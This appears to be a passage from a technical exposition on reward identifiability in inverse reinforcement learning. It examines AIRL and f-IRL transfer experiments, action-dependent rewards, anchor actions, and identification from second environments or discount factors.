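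With a state-only g, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL learned a shaped advantage. Fu and colleagues then drew a new transition matrix and tested both rewards on it. The policy optimized for the state-only reward performed as well as the one optimized for the true reward, while the policy optimized for the state-action reward did only slightly better than choosing actions at random. The log-policy reward in the two-button world failed in the same way once the wiring changed.

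Random environments like these should meet the kernel condition because, as shown earlier, transition matrices drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy it with probability one. Recovery would be less certain if each action led to a single randomly chosen state. In about 23 per cent of those environments, at least one state would have no predecessor, so behaviour would not reveal that state's reward.

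AIRL's own success is harder to explain. Theorem C.1 requires every action to have one certain outcome, and a random transition matrix usually violates this condition. If every action can lead to every state, the best classifier gives a reward that is too flat, as it did in the two-button world with unreliable buttons. Fu and colleagues do not say how their program dealt with this. The program had the transition matrix, because soft value iteration needs it, so it could have averaged h over the possible next states, which would remove the bias. The experiment supports the claim that behaviour in such environments determines a state-only reward, but it does not test the theorem about AIRL.

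### A moved wall and a disabled ant

Fu and colleagues also tested transfer on two simulated tasks with continuous states and actions. In the first, a point mass in a small maze must go round a wall on the left to reach its goal during training, and on the right at test time. In the second, a four-legged robot called the ant learns to run forwards, and at test time its two front legs are shrunken and disabled. In both tasks, they learned a reward in the original environment and then trained a new policy on it in the altered one.

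"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" compared AIRL with an earlier method that evaluates whole trajectories, and with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which learns a policy but no reusable reward. In the maze, only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. The trajectory-based method scored −41.8 (higher is better) with a state-only reward and −40.2 with a state-action reward, and the GAIL policy scored −29.9. State-action rewards encouraged the agent to follow its old path, which the maze wall now blocked.

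On the disabled ant, the mean scores over five runs were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Trajectory-based method, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| Trajectory-based method, state-action reward | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy, transferred unchanged | −58.8 |

The ant trained with the state-only AIRL reward learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its two hind legs, while the ant trained with a state-action AIRL reward did not move forward.

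The contrast between the two versions of AIRL is the most informative one, because both trained a new policy on the disabled ant. The GAIL policy was not retrained, which partly explains its low score. The trajectory-based method had already done badly on the healthy ant, where it scored 460.6 against the demonstrator's 1,537.9, so its failure on the disabled ant is weak evidence about state-only rewards.

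The score of 130.3 is 41 per cent of what the same training algorithm achieved with the true reward. If AIRL had recovered the reward up to a constant, the two scores should have been about equal, unless the recovered reward was harder to optimise for some other reason. The result is good evidence that a state-only reward transfers better than a state-action one in this task, but not that AIRL recovered the reward up to a constant.

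### Are the states of a moving body linked?

Neither Fu and colleagues nor *f-IRL* reports a check of decomposability, and Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard benchmarks are decomposable. Whether an environment is decomposable depends partly on what an action does.

The condition is easy to meet if an action directly sets how far the agent moves. For example, in one *f-IRL* task, each action moves a point by up to 1 along each axis of a 6-by-6 room. The point can also stay where it is, so all its positions are linked.

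A body with momentum is different. Suppose it moves along a line, and its state consists of its position x and velocity v. The agent applies a force, which changes the velocity to v', and over the next tenth of a second the body moves to

x' = x + 0.1 v'

For any force, x' − 0.1v' equals the old position x, so all the states that can follow a given state share the same value of x' − 0.1v'. This value is the same along any chain of links, so states with different previous positions are never linked, even through a chain. There are therefore at least as many link classes as positions, and the environment is not decomposable.

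Letting the body rest does not help, because bodies at rest in different places have different previous positions and so are in different classes. Walls and friction do not help either, because they change v' but not the rule that position changes only through velocity.

The general formula for the ambiguity shows which rewards the observer would confuse. Take any function κ of the previous position. The invisible change in reward is κ(x − 0.1v) − γκ(x). With γ = 0.99 and κ(x) = −10x, this equals

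−10(x − 0.1v) + 9.9x = v − 0.1x

Adding this to a reward of 0.1x gives a reward of v. An agent rewarded for being far to the right therefore behaves exactly like one rewarded for moving right. The velocities add up to the change in position, so the two discounted totals differ only by an amount fixed at the start.

If the bodies moved in this way, neither transfer test would reveal this ambiguity. Moving a wall or disabling a leg changes how hard it is to gain speed, but position still changes only through velocity, so both rewards still lead to the same behaviour. A test could distinguish the rewards only if the new environment moved the body without giving it velocity. Suppose a door instantly returned the agent to the start. An agent rewarded for position would avoid the door, while an agent rewarded for speed could run through it repeatedly.

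Real simulators often run several small physics steps for each action, so the final velocity need not exactly match the distance covered. This could link states that the simple model leaves separate. But the final velocity would still be close to the average velocity, so the two rewards would produce nearly the same behaviour, and an observer would need a great deal of data to distinguish them. An experimenter can also hide the position from the reward model, which rules out a reward for position by assumption.

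The simple model shows that a reward can transfer perfectly to a new maze or a damaged body even when it differs from the true reward by more than a constant. It does not establish whether every benchmark is decomposable.

### How well the tasks fit the other premises

Deterministic transitions are probably the easiest requirement to meet, because the physics simulator adds no randomness once an episode has started.

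It is less clear whether the true rewards were state-only. The standard ant task in OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection of test environments, rewards forward speed and penalizes the torques the agent applies at its joints, so its reward depends on the action. *f-IRL* describes Fu and colleagues' ant as a slightly modified version of the standard one, but neither paper gives its reward formula. If the modified ant kept the torque penalty, no state-only reward could equal the true one, and an agent trained on the learned reward would have no direct incentive to limit its torques. This could account for some of the gap between 130.3 and 315.5.

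Imitation in the original environment offers a partial check. If the true reward is state-only and the other premises hold, restricting g to states should not make AIRL imitate any worse. Fu and colleagues ran both versions with 50 demonstrations:

| Task | Demonstrator | AIRL, state-action | AIRL, state-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −179.6 | −204.7 | −221.5 |
| Ant | 1,537.9 | 1,238.6 | 1,089.3 |
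| Swimmer | 141.1 | 139.1 | 136.4 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,811.2 | 1,839.8 | 891.9 |

The restriction lowered the score only slightly on the swimmer but halved it on the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot. Either a reward that depends on the action or the form of g, which was a linear function of its inputs in these tasks, would explain the drop. Later results support the second explanation. With a neural network as its state-only reward, *f-IRL* matched or nearly matched the demonstrator on its version of the half-cheetah.

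In the maze, a linear function of the agent's coordinates cannot equal the true reward if that reward depends on the distance to the goal. It could still guide the agent in the right direction, which may be all the test requires.

The demonstrators were only approximately soft-optimal. Fu and colleagues trained them on the true reward with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using policies that draw actions from a normal distribution. The logarithm of a normal density is quadratic in the action, so such a policy can be exactly soft-optimal only if Q is also quadratic in the action. There is no reason to expect this for a robot whose feet make contact with the ground.

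### Later results on the ant

In 2020, *f-IRL* repeated the disabled-ant test. Its own method scored 141.1, and maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that fits the reward by maximum likelihood, scored 145.5. Both learned state-only rewards. The paper lists AIRL at 130.3 and the true reward at 315.5, the same numbers as in 2017.

The comparison between *f-IRL* and AIRL is weaker than it looks. The AIRL score comes from Fu and colleagues because the *f-IRL* experimenters could not reproduce it with their own implementation. They trained policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), while the older scores come from TRPO, so the 11-point difference may have nothing to do with the rewards. The paper also lists the GAIL policy's score on the ant as −29.9, but that is its score in the maze, and its ant score was −58.8. The number of demonstrations is 16 in one part of the paper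 and 32 in another.

With up to 50 demonstrations, the best run of *f-IRL* scored 232.5, which suggests that part of the gap to the true reward comes from limited data or unlucky runs. This score is not a fair basis for comparing methods, because it is the best of several runs and the scores beside it did not change.

The same paper found problems with AIRL before any change in the environment. Even after extensive tuning, its version of AIRL earned 19 per cent of the demonstrator's return on the half-cheetah and at most 1 per cent on the ant and two other robots. A new policy trained from scratch on AIRL's half-cheetah reward, in the original environment, earned a slightly negative return. Policies trained the same way on *f-IRL*'s rewards earned 82 to 102 per cent of the demonstrator's return across the four robots. Transition dynamics cannot explain AIRL's failure in the original environment.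 Every reward that fits the behaviour should reproduce it there, so AIRL had not found such a reward.

*f-IRL*'s success in retraining does not show that its rewards are correct either, because the log-policy reward would pass the same test.

### Whether the training algorithm is to blame

Others also had trouble transferring AIRL's rewards. Zhang and colleagues cite poor results from Arnob (2020), Xu et al. (2022) and Hoshino et al. (2022). In two 2024 papers, Zhang and colleagues argue that the problem comes from the algorithm that trains AIRL's learner, not from AIRL's design.

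Zhang and colleagues compared AIRL using SAC with AIRL using proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO learns mainly from fresh experience, while SAC stores old experience and reuses it. They trained both versions in the original environments, for 1.5 million steps in two mazes and 3 million on the ant. The demonstrators scored −7.73 and −10.61 in the mazes and 2,519.14 on the ant. AIRL with SAC learned faster and reached higher returns in all three environments.

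In the altered environments, the order was reversed. They tested five changes, with five runs of each method:

| Reward learned in | Transferred to |
|---|---|
| Maze with an opening on the right | Maze with an opening on the left |
| Maze with an opening on the right | More complicated maze |
| Maze with two barriers | The same more complicated maze |
| Ant | Ant with disabled legs |
| Ant | Ant with legs twice as long |

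Rewards learned with SAC transferred badly in every case. Rewards learned with PPO transferred well, especially when SAC then trained the new policy. In all five tests, that combination scored close to SAC trained with the true reward. Zhang and colleagues present the scores only as curves.

The results were stable. Rewards saved at six points late in training, between 4 and 5 million steps in the maze and between 9 and 10 million on the ant, all transferred well. Reducing the stored demonstrations from a million to 10,000 also did little harm.

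These transfer results are better than those of 2017, and they make it unlikely that AIRL's rewards fail to transfer in general. They do not show that AIRL recovers the true reward up to a constant, because neither paper compares the learned reward with the true one, and two very different rewards can lead the agent to the same goal in all the mazes tested.

The two papers also explain the failure of SAC differently. The earlier one attributes it to SAC's entropy bonus, using the theorem from the previous section, which assumes that the demonstrator's objective does not include entropy. In these tests the demonstrator was itself trained with SAC, so its objective did include entropy. Yet the paper reports collecting the demonstrations with a standard deviation of 0.01. If this refers to the spread of the demonstrator's actions, they were almost deterministic. For a soft-optimal agent to have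 so little spread, shifting an action 0.1 from its average would have to reduce expected return by 50λ. The demonstrations would then suggest much stronger preferences than the true reward gives.

The later paper's explanation is the reuse of old experience. The argument concerns the ratio of an action's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that collected the data. If the current policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the old policy chose them equally often, the ratio is 1.6 or 0.4, with a variance of 0.36. Multiplying updates by this ratio makes them noisier. But SAC normally does not use the ratio. It evaluates stored states with new actions drawn from the current policy. PPO does use it, because it takes several training steps on each batch of experience.

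The experiments cannot separate the two explanations because SAC differs from PPO in both its entropy bonus and its reuse of data. Zhang and colleagues also tried TD3, which reuses data but has no entropy bonus. Its returns varied too much between runs in the original maze for a useful comparison.

SAC's poor transfer may also come from the quantity that was transferred, rather than from g. The procedure printed in both papers transfers log D − log(1 − D), not g alone. This quantity contains the learner's old policy and shrinks to zero as the learner comes to match the demonstrator, so a learner that imitates better would have less reward to transfer. If the code follows the printed procedure, this could explain why SAC imitated better but transferred worse. Transferring g alone from both learners would show whether SAC learns a worse state-only reward.

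## Rewards that depend on actions, and other ways to remove the ambiguity

The ant's true reward may include a penalty for torque, as in the standard version. Many real rewards also depend on actions, because acting uses energy, time or money. An observer who assumes a state-only reward ignores this dependence. In some environments, no state-only reward fits the agent's behaviour, so the observer can detect the mistake. In others, the observer finds a state-only reward that fits perfectly but is wrong.

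### A cost the observer can detect

Suppose each "go" costs 0.3 in the three-state loop where the agent can stay or go, and nothing else changes (γ = 0.5, λ = 1). The log-odds now reflect this cost as well as the gain in value:

log-odds of go = −0.3 + 0.5 (v(next state) − v(current state))

| State | Probability of go, no cost | Probability of go, with cost | Log-odds with cost |
|---|---|---|---|
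| A | 0.731 | 0.677 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.731 | 0.690 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.119 | 0.080 | −2.44 |

The gains in value cancel around the loop but the costs add up, so the log-odds sum to −0.9. They would sum to zero under any state-only reward, so no such reward fits. After 1,000 visits to each state, the sum has a standard error of about 0.15, so the observer would almost certainly notice that it isn't zero.

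### A cost the observer cannot detect

Now suppose the agent starts in A, where it can stay or go to B. Once in B it stays there for ever and has nothing left to choose. Going costs c, and λ = 1. The agent's behaviour supplies one equation:

log-odds of go = −c + γ (v(B) − v(A))

An observer who assumes a state-only reward omits c and solves for v(B) − v(A). One equation with one unknown always has a solution here, but that solution is too low by c/γ. The inferred reward in B, relative to A, is therefore too low by (1 − γ)c/γ. In effect, the observer has replaced a one-time penalty with a small penalty at every step in B that has the same discounted total.

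For example, let γ = 0.9, and suppose B gives 0.1 more reward per step than A, but moving from A to B carries a penalty of 1.8. The agent leaves A with probability 0.117 at each step. The observer concludes that B gives 0.1 *less* reward per step than A, and an agent with that reward and no penalty would behave identically.

The mistake matters if someone builds a junction where the agent can enter either room without penalty and must then stay there. The agent would choose B with probability 0.711, but the observer predicts 0.289. If the 1.8 were instead a penalty for entering B through any door, the prediction would be right. The observer can't tell from the data from A whether the penalty belongs to the route or to the destination.

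### Which action-dependent rewards escape detection

Cao and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that two rewards fit the same policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping. A state-only reward therefore fits the policy produced by an action-dependent reward if and only if the action-dependent reward is a shaped version of that state-only reward.

Rewards for entering a state are of this kind, because a reward of w for entering a state has the same effect on behaviour as a reward of w/γ for being there one step later. Suppose an agent in a building loses 1 unit of reward for each floor it climbs and gains 1 for each floor it descends. Its reward passes as state-only, because the reward for each move is the old floor's number minus the new floor's number. If the agent gains nothing for descending and can also stay where it is, the observer can detect the penalty for climbing. The log-odds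 of climbing from one floor and of descending from the floor above, each relative to staying, then sum to −1 instead of zero (with λ = 1).

Each policy restriction counted earlier makes one combination of costs detectable. Most action-dependent rewards would therefore be detectable on the 100-cell grid, while in the loop only the sum of the costs can be detected. The example with A and B has no restrictions, so no action-dependent reward can be detected there.

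### An action with a known reward

Economists usually remove the ambiguity without assuming that the reward depends only on the state. In the approach of Magnac and Thesmar, the observer knows the reward of one action in every state. Kang calls it the anchor action and sets its reward to zero, but any known reward g(s) will do. If a_s is the anchor action in state s, the identity λ log π = Q − V gives

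V(s) = g(s) − λ log π(a_s|s) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a_s) V(s')

The only unknown in this equation is V. It describes the value of always taking the anchor action and collecting g(s) − λ log π(a_s|s) at each step. Since γ is below 1, the equation has exactly one solution, and the formula from Theorem 1 then gives the reward of every other action.

In the example with A and B, suppose the observer knows that staying in A earns 0 and that B earns 0.1 per step. Then V(B) = 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. The agent stays in A with probability 0.883, so V(A) = −log(0.883)/(1 − 0.9) = 1.245. The reward for going is therefore

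log(0.117) + 1.245 − 0.9 × 1 = −1.8

which is the true cost. With 1,000 observed choices in A, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.2.

The method needs no condition on the transitions, but the observer has to supply one number per state. It works even in the alternating pair, where assuming a state-only reward does not help, and when part of the state is outside the agent's control.

Kang calls the anchor a "normalization" rather than a restriction because it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. For any policy and any assumed anchor rewards, exactly one reward fits, so the assumed values cannot be tested against behaviour.

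If they are wrong by the same amount in every state, the recovered reward is wrong only by a constant. If the error varies between states, the recovered reward contains a non-constant shaping term and may mislead when the transitions change.

Kang's example is Rust's model of bus maintenance, in which the anchor action is replacing the engine and the analyst takes the cost of replacement as given. Suppose the old engine has a scrap value that falls with mileage, and the analyst leaves this out. The model will still fit the owner's past decisions, but the estimated rewards for keeping an engine will contain an error that depends on how fast mileage grew at the time. Predictions for buses that cover twice the distance each month will therefore generally be wrong.

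### A second environment

An observer who knows no rewards in advance can watch a second agent with the same reward in a different environment. The behaviour in each environment is consistent with a family of possible rewards, and the true reward belongs to both families.

In the two-button world, swapping the wiring distinguishes an agent that earns 1 in B from one that earns 0.9 for pressing button 2, because only the first changes its choices. If the reward combines a bonus for button 2 with an advantage for B, and the log-odds of button 2 are ℓ before the swap and ℓ' after it, then with λ = 1

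bonus = (ℓ + ℓ')/2 and advantage of B = (ℓ − ℓ')/(2γ)

In general, let the two environments have transition matrices T₁(a) and T₂(a), discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, and soft values v₁ and v₂. Setting the two expressions for the reward equal gives

λ (log π₂(a) − log π₁(a)) = (I − γ₁T₁(a)) v₁ − (I − γ₂T₂(a)) v₂  for every action a

These are nk equations in 2n unknowns. Cao and colleagues proved that the reward is identified up to a constant if the equations determine the values up to constants. Rolland and colleagues proved that this condition is also necessary, and restated it in a form that a computer can check, which is that the matrix of coefficients must have rank 2n − 1. The matrix had the required rank of 35 for all 100 pairs of random environments they drew with 18 states and 5 actions. Two versions of their 100-cell grid with different amounts of noise also met the condition.

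This approach requires a second environment in which actions have sufficiently different effects, and it assumes that the reward is the same in both environments. When k is at least 3, the observer can partly test that assumption, because there are more equations than unknowns.

### Two discount factors

The second agent can also act in the same environment, provided it discounts the future differently. Rolland and colleagues remark that observing both agents then identifies a general reward f(s,a) up to a constant, under the same kernel condition needed to identify a state-only reward from a single agent.

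The reason becomes clear if we subtract one agent's equation from the other's. The shared reward f(s,a) cancels, which leaves

λ (log π₁(a|s) − log π₂(a|s)) = Σ T(s'|s,a) κ(s') − (v₁(s) − v₂(s))

where κ = γ₁v₁ − γ₂v₂. The right side is the expected next value of one unknown function, plus a term that depends only on the state. The equation for a single agent with a state-only reward has the same form:

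λ log π(a|s) = γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s') + (r(s) − v(s))

In both cases, comparing two actions removes the state term and leaves an equation in T(a) − T(a0). If the common kernel contains only constants, the observer learns κ up to a constant. The equation above then gives v₁ − v₂, which together with κ determines v₁ and v₂.

For the converse, suppose some non-constant κ has the same expected next value u(s) whatever the action. Then add

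(κ − γ₂u)/(γ₁ − γ₂) to v₁ and (κ − γ₁u)/(γ₁ − γ₂) to v₂

This changes the reward by the same non-constant amount for both agents and leaves both policies as they were. (The printed proof breaks off before this step.)

The example with A and B satisfies the kernel condition, so a second discount factor should expose the hidden cost. The probabilities of leaving A are:

| Discount factor | B is 0.1 better, going costs 1.8 | B is 0.1 worse, going is free |
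|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.117 | 0.117 |
| 0.5 | 0.136 | 0.365 |

An impatient agent gives the immediate cost its full weight but cares much less about spending the future in a worse place.

This method requires two agents with the same reward and different discount factors, and the observer must know both discount factors. The last step divides by γ₁ − γ₂, which multiplies errors by 2.5 when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, and by 100 when they are 0.91 and 0.90.

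### What transfer requires

These methods aim to recover the reward up to a constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that nothing less is enough for transfer to arbitrary new dynamics. Take all the transition laws within some distance of the original one, however small. They prove that the rewards that fit the original behaviour lead to the same policies under all these laws if and only if they differ from the true reward only by constants. (Their theorem also covers agents that must keep certain expected costs below a limit, and requires transfer to every such limit.)

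The proof uses the idea of a second environment. Every such neighbourhood contains two transition laws under which only rewards that differ by a constant produce the same pair of policies. A reward that transfers to the whole neighbourhood must transfer to these two, so it must equal the true reward up to a constant. Therefore, if the reward may be any function of state and action, one agent's behaviour is never enough to recover such a reward.

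The theorem requires exact agreement. In a later paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the loss when the new transitions are close to the old ones, and the bound shrinks as the difference does. Their result covers small changes of every kind, including ones that give the agent some control over the weather. Weaker conditions are enough for someone who expects only certain changes.

Rolland and colleagues give the condition under which every reward that fits the existing data predicts an agent's behaviour in a particular new environment. The condition is that watching the agent there would not rule out any more rewards. They tested this on a grid with 400 states, where the state includes the wind direction and the wind pushes the agent one extra square. The agent can't affect the wind, so the reward can't be identified however many demonstrators there are. But four demonstrators under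 different wind distributions were enough to predict behaviour under others, and adding more didn't improve the predictions.

They found the same in a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. With 400 states and two levels of randomness, the matrix had rank 552 instead of the required 799, but the recovered reward still gave the right policy under much greater randomness. The observer could recover the reward exactly by assuming it was a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, existing capital after depreciation, and investment. That assumption leaves only three weights to find, but it helps only if these are the quantities that determine the firm's reward.

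### When a rank condition barely holds

The earlier two-state example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour shows how a pair of environments can pass the rank test and still lead to a reward that transfers badly. The recovered reward there is the reverse of the true one, −1 instead of 1 in state 1. The environments, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, are:

| Environment | Chance that the next state is 0 |
|---|---|
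| First demonstrator | 0.75 |
| Second demonstrator | 0.25, or 0.25 + β after action 0 in state 0 |
| Test | 1 after action 0 in state 0, otherwise 0 |

The reversed reward fits the first agent's behaviour exactly. The paper bounds the second agent's shortfall under that reward by a multiple of β, but for small β the shortfall is only about 1.1β², or 0.0001 when β = 0.01.

In the test environment, the agent can stay in state 0 or move to state 1, which it then never leaves. An agent with the true reward moves with probability 0.79 at each step, while an agent with the reversed reward moves with probability 0.04. This difference produces the loss of 4.81 given earlier, which includes the entropy bonus and assumes that the agent starts in either state with equal probability. (The test law as printed gives the agent its choice in state 1 instead of state 0, which would make the loss about 1.14.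 The published figure matches the law in the table.)

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how close a pair of environments is to failing the rank condition by using the angles between the environments' two spaces of shaping terms. The smallest angle is always zero because both spaces contain the constants. The rank condition holds exactly when the second angle, θ, is positive. If θ is small, the two families of possible rewards are nearly parallel, and a reward can lie close to both while being far from the point where they meet. In the example, θ shrinks in proportion to β.

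They prove that if both demonstrators are within ε of optimal for the recovered reward, the loss in any new environment is at most a constant times ε/sin²(θ/2). When θ is small, halving it means ε must be a quarter as large to give the same guarantee.

The constant is too large for the guarantee to be useful in practice. With two states, two actions, γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and rewards up to 1, it exceeds 10^14. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that such constants tend to be large and describe the worst case.

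Their experiment supports the general pattern. They recovered rewards from two demonstrators on a grid, one with a north wind and one with an east wind. They varied the wind's strength, meaning the chance that it moved the agent, from 1 to 100 per cent. Stronger winds made θ larger, and the recovered rewards were then closer to the true one. They also transferred better, both to a grid with a south wind and to a windless grid where each action had the effect that a different action had before.
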